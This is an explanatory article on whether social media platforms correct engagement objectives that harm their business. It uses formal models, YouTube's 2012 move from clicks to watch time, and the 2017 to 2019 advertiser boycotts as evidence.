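# Do platforms correct themselves when engagement objectives hurt their business?

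## The claim that markets correct bad engagement objectives

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts, videos or accounts each user of an online service sees. Recommender systems produce Facebook's News Feed, YouTube's suggested videos and TikTok's stream of clips. The companies that run them cannot directly observe whether a user's time was well spent, so they build the software to increase a behaviour they can count, such as clicks, watch time or comments. This behaviour, called the engagement objective, is a proxy for what the company or the user really wants.

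Clicks can be a misleading proxy, because a system that maximises them promotes a deceptive headline as readily as a good article. This is one reason YouTube replaced clicks with watch time in 2012. A common view is that such mistakes do not last, because a service that annoys its users loses them and then its advertisers, so the company changes the objective.

Commercial backfire is a loss of users, usage, advertisers or revenue that the engagement objective causes. Self-correction is a lasting change that the company makes to the objective because it has suffered or expects such a loss, and not because a court or regulator ordered it. The common view that markets correct bad engagement objectives combines two claims, that bad objectives backfire and that backfire leads to self-correction, and either can be false even if the other is true.

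### How a feed ranker works

When someone opens a feed, the ranker starts with a pool of items it could show. For each item, statistical models trained on past behaviour estimate the probability that this particular user will like it, comment on it, reshare it, and so on. The ranker multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and sorts the items by the total:

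score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(reshare) + …

The sum can include predicted watch time in the same way. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) describes most recommender systems as sorting by predicted engagement.

A ranker's engagement objective depends on the weights it gives to actions such as likes, comments and reshares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ranker predicts a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a comment and 0.2% of a reshare for a friend's holiday photograph. For a provocative post about a local election, it predicts 4%, 4% and 1%. If every action has a weight of 1, the photograph scores 0.112 and the election post 0.090, so the photograph ranks first. If a like has a weight of 1, a comment 10 and a reshare 20, the photograph scores 0.24 and the election post 0.64, so the same user sees the election post first. Facebook changed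 its weights in this way in 2018, when it began to rank by "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a weighted count of comments, reactions, reshares and similar acts.

An engagement objective affects a company's revenue through several steps. The weights determine which posts people see, and creators and publishers make more of the posts that do well. The resulting feed affects how long people stay and whether they come back next week. Advertising revenue is roughly the hours people spend multiplied by the number of ads per hour and the price of each ad. A bad objective can therefore reduce revenue by leading people to use the service less. It can also lead advertisers to pay less for the same attention, because they do not want to appear beside content that could damage their reputation, a concern known as brand safety. Both losses come late in this process, whereas pursuing an objective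 harder normally increases the measured behaviour early on.

### The claim and its opponents

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave the best-known statement of the claim on 5 October 2021. Frances Haugen, a former employee, had testified to a US Senate committee that day about the company's internal research. In a note to staff that he also published, reproduced on a mailing list as *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, he called it "deeply illogical" to think that Facebook pushes angry content for profit. He wrote that the company makes its money from advertising, that advertisers keep telling it they do not want their ads next to such content, and that the "moral, business and product incentives all point in the opposite direction."

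In the same note, Zuckerberg offers the MSI change as evidence of good faith, writing that Facebook made it knowing that people would spend less time on the service. A company that gives up usage for its users' well-being may deserve credit, but it is acting against a commercial incentive, at least in the short run, so the change is not an example of the market correcting a bad objective.

Nick Clegg, then the company's vice-president for global affairs, had made the commercial argument some months earlier in *You and the Algorithm* (Clegg, 2021), where he rejected the idea that users are powerless victims of systems that companies run for profit. In a passage that The Independent's *Nick Clegg wrote 5000 words about your Facebook news feed* quotes, he pointed to the advertisers who had boycotted Facebook the year before over hateful content, and concluded that "Facebook's financial self-interest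 is to reduce it". The newspaper contrasted this with a leaked remark Zuckerberg made at the time of the boycott, that Facebook would not change its policies because of a threat to "any percent of our revenue". The two positions are hard to reconcile, but a company might refuse to give in to a public threat and still, over the years, build a service that advertisers like to buy space on.

Haugen argued that harm and revenue can rise together. Gulf News' *He hits back at claims Facebook fuels division, harms children* reported that, in a television interview two days before the hearing, she described conflicts between the public's good and Facebook's in which the company repeatedly chose "its own interests like making more money". A week after her testimony, the Senate Commerce Committee (2021) wrote to Zuckerberg that, according to her, Facebook's own research had found that its platforms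 play a part in spreading hate. If material that provokes people also holds their attention, and the company sells that attention, a more harmful feed can be more profitable.

Part of this dispute is about which harms count. Zuckerberg and Clegg both pointed to advertisers, who object to certain content appearing beside their brand. A detergent company has reason to worry about a racist post above its advertisement, but much less reason to worry about a fifteen-year-old still watching harmless dance videos at two in the morning. Even if the brand-safety argument is correct, it covers only the first kind of harm.

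### What self-correction requires

For the market to correct a bad objective, four conditions have to hold together.

Markets can correct a bad engagement objective only if the harm it causes reduces usage or advertising demand, and much harm does neither. A user may regret the hours spent on a feed and still return the next day, and someone hurt by a false rumour may never have opened the app. Harm to people who don't use the platform does not affect the company's finances unless advertisers, journalists or governments act on it.

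Users and advertisers must also have somewhere else to go. Social networks are hard to leave because of the network effect, the rise in a service's value to each user as more people use it. Someone who dislikes the feed but whose relatives, school groups and customers are all on it gives up a great deal by leaving on their own, even if everyone would be happy to leave together. Similarly, a small shop that finds most of its buyers through one platform cannot easily move its advertising budget elsewhere, even if its owner dislikes the content.

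The company then has to detect the loss and trace it to the objective. Its main tool is the A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Such tests are good at measuring quick, direct effects but poor at measuring slow effects or effects that pass through other people. If a new ranking leads creators to make worse videos, the group on the old ranking sees the worse videos too, so the comparison misses the damage.

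Lastly, managers have to act on what they know. A team with a quarterly target for time spent has little reason to abandon a change that raises time spent, even when a colleague has a good argument that users will leave next year. Senior managers can overrule the team, but only if they believe the forecast and are willing to report a weaker quarter.

### A gain that lasts sixteen months

A calculation shows how far apart in time the gain and the loss can be. Suppose that a service's monthly churn, the share of users who stop using it each month, is 1.0%. A change to the ranking raises the time each remaining user spends by 5% but also raises monthly churn to 1.3%. After *t* months, total usage is 1.05 × (0.987 ÷ 0.990)ᵗ times what it would have been without the change.

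| Months after the change | Users left, old ranking | Users left, new ranking | Total usage against the old path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 98.7% | +4.7% |
| 12 | 88.6% | 85.5% | +1.2% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 81.1% | 0.0% |
| 24 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −2.4% |
| 36 | 69.6% | 62.4% | −5.9% |

A four-week test shows a gain of nearly 5% in total usage. After about 16 months, usage falls below what the old ranking would have produced. Because of the early gains, cumulative usage since launch takes about three years to fall behind. The table leaves out new users. If just enough of them joined steadily to replace the old ranking's losses, usage would fall below the old ranking's level after about 18 months instead of 16.

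The test may still contain evidence of the problem. In two groups of a million users each, about 10,000 people would leave under the old ranking and 13,000 under the new one, a difference far too large to be due to chance. A company that judged the test by churn would see the problem in the first month, while one that judged it by total time would launch the change. But the example assumes that churn rises at once, which makes the problem easier to detect. If people put up with a worse feed for half a year before leaving, a four-week test would not reveal the problem, whichever metric the company used.

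### What users' departure can and cannot correct

Several formal models describe the steps by which a platform's engagement objective affects its revenue. They show which assumptions the claim depends on, but they do not measure any real platform's losses.

The first assumption is that a service which serves its users badly will lose them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, examine it through a user with two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. They compare the situation to a bowl of potato chips at a party: a guest who empties the bowl may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will take it away. With probability *p*, which the authors call moreishness, an item catches the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next one without deciding anything. Otherwise the reflective self chooses whether to stay. The reflective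 self gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. Every item also costs *W*, the value of doing something else. The expected length of a session, in items, and the user's expected net benefit are then:

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each line, the first term is the part of the session the user wanted, and the second is the part that came after they had had enough. With *v* = 3, *W* = 1, *q* = 0.5 and no moreishness (*p* = 0), the user sees two items and gains 4. The session lasts three items with a gain of 3 at *p* = 0.5, five items with a gain of 1 at *p* = 0.75, and six items with a gain of zero at *p* = 0.8. Beyond that point, the reflective self, which decides whether to open the app, expects a net loss and stays away. The company therefore sees usage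 rise from two items to six and then drop to none, with no gradual decline to warn it.

This is a weak form of market discipline. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when moreishness is the only thing the company can vary, the setting that maximises session length leaves the user with zero benefit. A company that knew the point at which users would leave could stop just short of it and keep users who were no better off for staying. The threat of departure therefore ensures only that the service is at least as good as the user's next best option. The model's assumptions are also fairly favourable to the claim. Its users foresee their own lapses correctly and have no friends on the service to hold them there, and its company wants to please users and errs only because it sees nothing except their behaviour.

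Engagement can still be a good measure in some settings. The same paper shows that maximising engagement gives users close to the best possible result if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. A company can find out which situation it is in by asking users how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction starts to fall as sessions get longer, users probably regret the extra minutes. Surveys yield far less data than clicks do, so they work better as a check on the objective than as a replacement for it.

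A platform can miss the harm even when users don't act on impulse. In the model of Besbes and colleagues, users choose sensibly from whatever they see. Most prefer popular items, and a few would get great value from niche ones. When those few are rare enough, a system that maximises engagement never shows niche items and so never learns who would love them. The model compares this system with a policy that shows a mix of both kinds at the start and then adapts to what each user picks. For a fairly patient platform, the mixed policy raises users' total benefit by 53.4% and lowers engagement by 0.12%. In a test that measured engagement, the mixed policy would therefore look slightly worse, despite the large gain to users.

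### When the company itself would gain from a change

Other models give the claim more support, because in them the engagement objective harms the company that uses it. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) adds the people who make the content. Each creator divides effort between quality, which users like, and tricks such as clickbait, which users dislike but which raise engagement with less effort. Users consume an item only if it leaves them no worse off than their alternative. Creators who compete for the top of an engagement ranking therefore add tricks until the user has almost nothing left to gain. If users are all alike and would get some benefit even from content made with no effort, engagement ranking leaves them worse off than random selection would.

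Once creators have adjusted to it, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality would, even though by definition it produces the most on any fixed stock of content. The proof covers a particular case with two creators, clickbait tricks that take them no effort, and many kinds of user who differ in how much clickbait they tolerate. With identical users, the result reverses. Where the result holds, the company has a commercial reason to change its objective but will have trouble discovering it. An A/B test on a small share of users would still favor ranking by engagement, because the test doesn't change the stock of content. The company would also need to measure quality, which it cannot observe directly.

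The paper checks one part of the model against a survey in which 1,730 people rated tweets from their own feeds. If anger stands for tricks and likes stand for quality, the model predicts that angrier tweets will tend to have more likes. They did, though the correlation was weak (0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed). Likes are a doubtful measure of quality here because they are a form of engagement.

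*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models a company that correctly balances immediate revenue against keeping users satisfied. Each item it shows brings in some revenue and makes the user slightly more or less satisfied. Accumulated satisfaction determines the chance that the user is still there at the next step. Users who have left can return, but with a lower probability, and this reduction is called friction. The company maximises its long-run revenue, with future revenue discounted. It often shows content that earns less today because a satisfied user is worth more later. When friction is high, the company earns less overall, but it may choose more satisfying content and end up with more engaged users.

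Self-correction works here as its defenders describe, but only under demanding assumptions. The company must know how satisfaction affects return visits, or be able to learn it from a long series of users, and it must be patient enough to act on what it knows. Such a company would have predicted the sixteen-month crossing and rejected the change, but a company that knew only the result of its four-week test would not have.

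### Why competition can make matters worse

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) shows that, if the problem is that users have nowhere else to go, whether more competition would help depends on how much spare attention they have. In the model, each platform chooses how addictive to be. A more addictive service is less worth joining but takes up more of a person's time once they join. Users can join as many platforms as they like, and each platform earns money in proportion to the time users spend on it.

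When attention is scarce, a monopolist with a good service already gets all the time its user has to give, so it gains nothing by making the service more addictive. If a rival enters, each platform can take time from the other, so both become more addictive. With the functions used in the paper's illustration and a time budget of 0.5, the user's net benefit is about a fifth lower with two platforms (0.112) than with one (0.143). When attention is plentiful, competition has the opposite effect. A monopolist makes its service so addictive that the user is only just willing to join, while a competitor restrains it by giving the user an alternative.

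A further result is that if addictive features are costly enough to develop, competing platforms become more addictive than is good for their own profits. All of them would earn more under a common cap on addictiveness, but any platform that held back alone would lose users' time to the others. So no company corrects its objective, even though the commercial loss is real and every manager may be aware of it.

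These conclusions depend on people using several services at once. If each user could join only one, competition would drive addictiveness to zero, because platforms would compete only to be worth joining. The model also assumes that users can see how addictive a service is before they join, and it leaves out network effects. Funding matters too, because platforms that charge a flat price and earn nothing from extra minutes choose zero addictiveness.

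Advertising can weaken the incentive to provide quality in another way. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) models a platform that can both charge its users and show them ads. As each ad earns more, the platform wants to reach more people, including those who would pay very little. It then cannot charge keener users as much for a better product, so investing in quality becomes less worthwhile. In a worked example, as ads become more profitable, the best level of quality for the platform drops to zero at a single cutoff rather than declining gradually.

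Theory alone is not enough to determine which of these situations a given platform is in. The answer depends on what the company maximised, what went wrong, who was harmed, how the company found out, what it changed, and whether the change lasted. How the company found out needs particular care, because advertisers, newspapers and regulators often press a company in the same few months, and a change that followed a fall in revenue may have had another cause. It can take years to establish whether a change lasted.

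## YouTube replaces clicks with watch time, 2012

In March 2012, YouTube began ranking recommendations by watch time, the number of minutes people spend watching, instead of by clicks. No court or regulator ordered the change, and the engineer who proposed it expected it to reduce advertising revenue at first. The case therefore shows what can lead a company to abandon a bad objective voluntarily.

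### What ranking by clicks produced

Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, when the team's main aim was to increase views. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), which draws on an interview with Goodrow, views shot up when engineers trained the recommender to maximise clicks. The team took this for success until it found that many people who clicked were hopping quickly from one video to the next instead of watching long videos to the end.

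Goodrow gave the example of a viewer who searches for footage of a recent fight. The recommender offers a video with a picture of a punch and a title about a knockout, but the video only shows a man in his living room talking about the fight. The viewer tries three more and is disappointed each time. Those four videos add four views to the total, while the real footage would have added one, so a frustrated viewer could look more valuable than a satisfied one.

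A click raised a video's view count and its chance of being recommended again, even if the viewer left at once, and creators learned to exploit this. Clive Thompson (2020) reports in Wired that it encouraged racy and misleading thumbnails, the small pictures that advertise each video. YouTube admitted as much with the aside "Cleavage thumbnails, anyone?" in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, a post for creators published some months after the switch.

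### The switch and its cost

Goodrow proposed the new objective in September 2011, in an email to YouTube's leaders with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". Winning the argument took six months, according to *Stretch* (Wojcicki and Goodrow, 2018), a chapter of John Doerr's management book *Measure What Matters*. (Susan Wojcicki became YouTube's chief executive in 2014.) One objection was that the change would reduce advertising revenue. YouTube showed ads only before a video began, so fewer starts meant fewer ads, and Goodrow expected a "significant money hit, at least at the start".

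Colleagues from Google Search objected for a different reason. Their product aimed to send people to another site as quickly as possible. Goodrow asked them to imagine a user who wants to know how to tie a bow tie. One video teaches it in a minute. Another lasts ten minutes and is full of jokes, and the viewer may or may not be able to tie the tie at the end. Goodrow wanted YouTube to rank the longer video first, arguing that people who watch for longer are happier. Even in this example, watch time was an imperfect proxy for what the user had asked for, which was to learn how to tie a bow tie.

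The new ranking went live on 15 March 2012, and views fell by about 20% in one day. Goodrow told Business Insider that he swung between pride and panic until he saw in the data that as many people were visiting as before and watch time was rising. Some creators lost much of their audience and advertising income. One of them rang to say he would have to go back to work because he could no longer pay his mortgage.

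It is less clear how total viewing time changed. Softpedia (2012), a technology news site, reported that it had fallen along with views, whereas YouTube told creators that it had risen immediately. Softpedia put the average time per view at 2.96 minutes in March 2011, 3.39 in January 2012 and 3.95 by May. Business Insider, citing AdWeek, reported that the average rose from one minute to four, which looks like a garbled account of a one-minute rise to about four.

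Simple arithmetic narrows the disagreement. If views fall by 20%, time per view has to rise by 25% to keep total viewing level. It rose by 17% between January and May, which would leave total viewing about 7% lower if views stayed 20% down. Over the full year, Softpedia reported that views were back at roughly their level of a year before and that time per view had grown by a third, so total viewing should also have grown by about a third. These sums are only a rough check, because Softpedia gave no source for its figures and dated the start of the slide to January, two months before the launch date that Goodrow gives.

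YouTube's managers accepted the loss of views because they expected longer viewing to earn more later. A video that people keep watching has room for an ad in the middle, and people who spend longer on the site see more ads overall. The managers were also thinking of television, and YouTube's post to creators compared its 4 billion hours of viewing a month with the several hours of television that the average household watched each day.

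Neither Goodrow nor Wojcicki mentions a fall in users, advertisers or revenue before the change, and views had been growing quickly. The team acted on its own measurements of what viewers did after clicking and a forecast that watch time would be better for the business. This was self-correction if missed growth counts as an expected loss. But it did not depend on anyone leaving YouTube, and the fault was easy to find because viewers who abandon a video do so within seconds and the company records it.

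Two other circumstances made the decision easier. Softpedia noted that, as far as Google had revealed, YouTube had never made a profit, so Google was already accepting losses for the sake of growth. Watch time was also more closely tied to the company's long-run revenue than clicks were. A company has good reason to replace a proxy that fails both its users and itself, so this decision is weak evidence of what it will do when a proxy fails only its users.

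### How watch time enters the ranking

The best-known technical description of YouTube's ranking came four years later, from Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*. The ranker they describe sorts videos mainly by expected watch time per impression, where an impression is one showing of a video's title and thumbnail to one person:

expected watch time = P(click) × average minutes watched after a click

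The engineers estimate this with a modified form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting the odds of a yes-or-no event, in this case a click. They give each impression that led to a click a weight equal to the time the person then spent watching, and each impression without a click a weight of one. For *N* impressions, of which *k* led to clicks, the odds that the model learns are then:

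odds = total minutes watched ÷ (N − k)

When clicks are rare, *N* − *k* nearly equals *N*, so the odds are close to the minutes watched per impression. *Notes of YouTube Recommendation 2016* (2020) reaches the same result by a different method.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that YouTube shows each of two videos 1,000 times. The misleading video gets 100 clicks, and people who click watch for half a minute on average. The real fight footage gets 40 clicks and an average of five minutes. A ranker that maximises clicks puts the misleading video first, because its click rate is 10% and the footage's is 4%. A ranker that uses the weighted odds divides the total minutes watched by the number of impressions without a click. It puts the footage first, because the footage scores 200 ÷ 960, or 0.208, and the misleading video scores 50 ÷ 900, or 0.056.

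Clicks still count under this formula. If two videos hold their viewers equally well, the one with the more tempting thumbnail ranks higher. The new objective penalized videos with misleading thumbnails, but it still rewarded thumbnails that promised a lot. Using data that YouTube began to give creators in 2018, Wilson found in *Clickbait Works!* that click-through rate was by far the most important predictor of how many views a new video got from the recommender.

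### A billion hours a day

In November 2012 Shishir Mehrotra, who ran the technical side of YouTube, announced a target of one billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. People were then watching about 100 million hours a day, according to Thompson, so watch time had to grow by about 78% a year. Managers told employees that the target mattered more than any other measure, including revenue, The Information reported in *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts*. YouTube therefore deliberately gave short-run revenue little influence on its objective during those four years.

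Goodrow told Mehrotra that he would resign if YouTube missed the deadline. Wojcicki and Goodrow write that from then on, the company measured how everything it did affected watch time, and managers had to agree beforehand to any change that might slow progress. Wojcicki calls the goal "a religion" and says she worried that it could do damage if it wasn't managed properly. Total hours watched don't show whether growth comes from new users or from existing users watching more. Wojcicki recalls research showing that YouTube had more to gain from attracting new users than from "getting teenage boys to watch twice as much YouTube", and adds that advertisers wanted new users too.

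By 2016 each gain was very small. Shortform's *Marketing OKR Examples*, a summary of the chapter, counts about 150 changes that year worth roughly 0.2% each, or about 35% in total if all of them lasted. YouTube reached a billion hours on 22 October 2016. Goodrow (2017) announced the milestone in *You know what's cool?* and still described watch time as the better way to tell whether a viewer had really enjoyed a video.

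### What watch time missed

A longer video can get more watch time even if the extra minutes aren't any good. Creators noticed this within months, and YouTube said in its 2012 post that some were deliberately lengthening their videos. It warned them that this might not work, because people leave a video that drags. That is true of videos that lose their viewers, but if people watch the same fraction of a video after its length doubles, its expected watch time doubles too.

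The recommender did favour length. Pew Research Center (2018) simulated 174,117 viewing sessions, each starting with a video from a popular English-language channel and following four recommendations, each picked at random from the top five. The videos got longer and more popular as the sessions went on. The study does not show that creators were padding their videos, because simulated viewers cannot show what real people chose to watch and a long video may be long for good reasons.

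Watch time also includes minutes that people later regret. In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Goodrow recalled flicking through television channels late at night and ending up watching the action film *Under Siege 2*. If someone had asked him the next day, he would have said he wished he had gone to bed. Kleinberg and colleagues' model attributes such minutes to the impulsive self, but a recommender that counts minutes counts them the same as any others.

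To address this, YouTube surveys some viewers about a video they have watched, asking them to give it one to five stars and say why. Only time spent on videos that receive four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Most people never fill in a survey, so engineers train a model on the responses to predict how everyone else would have answered. They keep some responses out of the training to check the predictions, as Goodrow (2021) explains in *On YouTube's recommendation system*.

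A YouTube spokeswoman said the recommender turned to "satisfaction" in 2016, according to *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019). The article also reported that the company had since introduced an internal metric called "quality watch time", which influenced search results, advertising and payments to creators as well as recommendations, although staff had not yet settled how it worked. YouTube would not say whether it had abandoned watch time. By 2019 advertisers had boycotted the site over offensive videos, and the new metrics were partly meant to favour videos that advertisers would find more palatable, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the surveys alone.

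Bergen and Shaw point out that the change could slow the growth of advertising revenue. They also describe a weakness in the surveys, which is that fans of a channel give it high marks whatever it broadcasts. For example, Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes on its five most recent videos. Goodrow acknowledges the problem in his 2021 article, writing that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. Surveys can detect a viewer's regret but not harm to other people.

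### The tabloid demotion of 2015

The most direct support for the claim comes from a decision in 2015, when YouTube noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos on people's homepages and stopped recommending them. Wojcicki and Goodrow give the example of a video called "World's Worst Parents", whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. Three weeks into the new policy, watch time was down by half a percent. Managers kept the policy anyway, and after three months watch time had risen above its earlier level. Wojcicki and Goodrow believe that people looked for more satisfying videos once the gruesome ones were harder to find.

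In his 2021 article Goodrow reports only the gain, an increase of 0.5% over two and a half months compared with having no limits. The two versions are compatible if the early loss turned into a gain between the third week and the tenth. YouTube has not published the test's size, margin of error or design. The effect is probably real, since the company was making decisions on changes of 0.2%. But the company chose which result to publish, and published it while critics were accusing it of profiting from bad videos.

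Taken at face value, the result means that sensational videos reduced YouTube's watch time in the long run, so the company's interest matched its viewers'. The chapter refers to watch time "in this group", which suggests that YouTube compared a group of viewers under the policy with others. If so, the recovery came from a change in what those viewers watched, because creators would have had little reason to make different videos for one group. The recovery took between three weeks and three months to appear. Half a percent of watch time then equaled two or three of the small improvements that engineers were working hard to find, so a company that judged the policy by watch time after three weeks would have dropped it.

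The recovery in watch time cannot explain the decision, because the managers had already made it. They said they wanted to give viewers a better experience, reduce clickbait and grow responsibly. They may have hoped that watch time would return, but when they decided, they could see only a loss. They also kept the objective and made an exception for one kind of video. So the episode is good evidence that a platform can remove some harmful content without a lasting loss of viewing time, but much weaker evidence that market pressure would have made it do so. YouTube reported no effect on revenue or on how many people kept using the site.

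### Satisfaction and Shorts since 2025

YouTube now describes its objective more broadly. Todd Beaupré, its senior director of growth and discovery, said in September 2026 that the recommender aims at long-term value to users, which the company judges by whether they come back and feel they got value from the site. He said that no single metric is a good indicator of value and that the company does not want to assume "all time is valuable", because a viewer may, for example, sit through a video waiting for a payoff that never comes. The weights differ between people and devices, so time spent may count for more on a television and a like or dislike for more on a phone. As PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* (2026) observes, Beaupré was speaking to a colleague on a YouTube-run channel and gave no data to check his account against.

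Goodrow made a similar case under oath in February 2026, in a Los Angeles trial over the mental health of a young woman who had used YouTube since she was six. Dawn (2026) reported that he told the court "YouTube is not designed to maximize time," while the plaintiff's lawyer showed him company documents that made viewer engagement a priority. The lawyer also produced internal documents that cited outside research on the harm of watching for too long, according to Channels TV's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026). Goodrow agreed that children should not lose sleep over YouTube and pointed to its viewing timers and break reminders.

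The company still reports hours of watch time to investors. In Alphabet's *Neal Mohan, Chief Executive Officer of YouTube* (2025), a transcript of a conference talk that May, Mohan cites over a billion hours of watch time on television sets. On a call that October, Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, credited the recommender with "robust watch time growth" in the areas that matter most for revenue, including Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. PPC Land's report on changes to Shorts (2025) records that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, said on the same call that an hour of Shorts in the United States now earned more than an hour of ordinary video. The company still measures both use and income by the hour, even if it now gives a higher rank to viewing that satisfies people.

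Shorts also changes what YouTube can learn from viewers' behaviour. Beaupré said short video succeeded because a swipeable feed "eases the burden of decisionmaking" for people who feel overwhelmed by choice. That may be convenient, but it also removes the moments when the reflective self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model would decide to stop. Direct reports of dissatisfaction are therefore especially useful in such a feed. In June 2026 YouTube removed the dislike button from Shorts, leaving viewers to express displeasure through "Not interested" and "Don't recommend this channel", according to AIR Media-Tech's *2026 YouTube Algorithm Updates*.

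## Advertisers leave YouTube, 2017 and 2019

YouTube stopped optimizing for clicks in 2012 without any reported loss of advertisers. Between March 2017 and February 2019, some of the world's largest advertisers pulled their ads from YouTube on three occasions because the ads had appeared with videos they didn't want to be associated with. These boycotts are a more direct test of Zuckerberg's and Clegg's argument that advertisers discipline a platform. YouTube responded each time, mostly by changing which videos carry ads. It also changed what its recommender promotes, though it is harder to establish how much advertisers influenced that change.

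### Three boycotts in two years

In early 2017 The Times of London found ads running with YouTube videos that promoted terrorism or anti-Semitism. The British government and the Guardian newspaper took their ads off the site, and the marketing group Havas withdrew its British clients' ads, the Bangkok Post reported. Google apologised on 20 March, as Marks & Spencer and HSBC were also leaving, according to Fortune's *Google Apologizes After YouTube Content Fiasco* (2017). By 23 March more than 250 organisations had stopped advertising on YouTube in Britain, according to Telecompaper's *AT&T, Verizon lead US advertisers abandoning YouTube* (2017). AT&T and Verizon, the largest American wireless carriers, stopped advertising with Google except on its search engine, and Johnson & Johnson paused its YouTube ads worldwide.

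More companies left in November 2017, after The Times and the BBC reported on videos of young children, many of which the children seemed to have uploaded themselves. Tens of thousands of "predatory" accounts had left explicit comments on children's videos, according to The Drum (2017). One clip had 6.5 million views, according to a Reuters story in Business Standard, *Brands pull YouTube ads over images of children*. Morris (2017) reported in *Major Advertisers Flee YouTube Over Videos Exploiting Children* that Mars, Adidas and Diageo had suspended their campaigns. Lidl, Deutsche Bank and Cadbury maker Mondelez also suspended theirs.

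In February 2019 complaints about YouTube extended to its recommender. Matt Watson, a video blogger, posted a 20-minute film about comments that directed people to suggestive moments in videos of young girls. *Disney, Epic Games Pull YouTube Ads After Blogger Makes 'Pedophilia Ring' Claim* (Bergen, De Vynck and Palmeri, 2019) reports that the film showed how clicking on one of these videos led to recommendations for similar ones. Disney, Nestlé's American companies, the food company Dr. Oetker and Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, held back their spending. YouTube said that advertisers had spent less than $8,000 on the videos in question over the previous 60 days, and promised refunds. Companies withheld whole YouTube budgets even though so little had been spent on these videos, so they were evidently worried about their reputations.

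Google said in December 2017 that most of the advertisers who had left that spring had come back, according to Axios' *Google: Most YouTube advertisers have returned since boycott* (2017). AT&T stayed away for nearly two years and returned on 18 January 2019, Dang (2019) reported for Reuters in *AT&T ads returning to YouTube, two years after pulling back over content*. It left again about five weeks later over the comments on children's videos, according to Dawn's *Nestle, AT&T and others pull YouTube ads over pedophile concerns* (2019).

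### What Google lost

In March 2017 analysts at the brokerage Nomura Instinet estimated that the boycott, together with the cost of fixing the problem, could reduce YouTube's revenue that year by as much as 7.5%, or about $750 million. *Why the YouTube Ad Boycott Could Cost Google $750 Million* (Ingram, 2017) also reported that RBC Capital Markets expected a minimal effect, because the affected part of the business brought in only about 10% of Google's revenue. IOL noted that Google made most of its $79.4 billion of advertising revenue in 2016 from search, and that AT&T and Verizon had kept their search ads.

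RBC seems to have been closer. Axios reported that the boycott barely affected Google's overall revenue for the quarter. That is weak evidence about YouTube, because Google did not publish YouTube's revenue separately at the time. If Nomura's full $750 million had been lost evenly over the last three quarters of 2017, the loss would have been $250 million a quarter, little more than 1% of the roughly $20 billion Google was taking from advertising each quarter. YouTube's managers could have felt a loss of that size acutely without investors seeing it in the parent company's results.

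The longer record also suggests that YouTube could grow without any particular advertiser. In early February 2019, two weeks before Watson posted his film, Sundar Pichai described YouTube as a key contributor to Google's growth in the last quarter of 2018. AT&T, one of the biggest advertisers in the United States, had kept its ads off YouTube for that entire quarter. *YouTube Nears Major Milestone Amid Emphasis on Subscriptions* (Abril, 2019) reported that YouTube had nearly 2 billion logged-in users a month.

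### Changing which videos carry ads

YouTube responded mainly with demonetisation, which removes ads from a video but leaves the video on the site. Software makes the first decision, and the creator can then request a human review. YouTube had rules about suitable content before 2017, but from March of that year it disabled ads on far more videos.

YouTube also restricted which creators could earn a share of advertising revenue. They earn it through the YouTube Partner Program, which had opened to almost everyone in 2012. *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply* (Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh, 2023) describes how YouTube later narrowed entry. In early 2017 it began to require 10,000 lifetime views. From February 2018 a channel needed 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of watch time over the previous twelve months, and existing partners who fell short of either lost their place.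 YouTube counted a view after 30 seconds, so a channel could have met the 2017 requirement with as little as 83 hours of viewing, accumulated over any number of years.

YouTube said that 99% of the channels it was removing from its partner programme had earned less than $100 in the past year, and that 90% had earned less than $2.50 in the last month. Ads ran only with partners' videos at that time, so a smaller programme left YouTube's staff fewer channels to check. YouTube did not accuse the removed channels of wrongdoing, and Abou El-Komboz and colleagues point out that most of the creators had made nothing objectionable.

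Advertisers almost certainly caused these changes. In December 2017 Susan Wojcicki, YouTube's chief executive, wrote that the company wanted advertisers to have "peace of mind" about where their ads appeared. AT&T's return took 22 months of work with Google and three tests of where its ads ran, according to Carter (2019), the carrier's chief brand officer. The last test used a custom list of content categories, and none of AT&T's ads appeared with offensive videos. According to AdExchanger's *AT&T Returns To YouTube; Facebook Faces New FTC Fine* (2019), YouTube had meanwhile changed its entry threshold and the amount of checking by people and software.

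None of this required YouTube to recommend different videos. A video that spreads hatred can lose its ads and still reach millions of people through the recommender, and an advertiser concerned only with brand safety then has no reason to complain. YouTube responded to a commercial loss without correcting its engagement objective.

Losing ads does not necessarily put the makers of such videos out of business either. Tubefilter (2022) reported on a Cornell Tech study of how 130,000 channels earn money. The study found that channels with "problematic" content were 12% more likely than others to use sources outside the Partner Program, such as merchandise, affiliate schemes and payments from fans.

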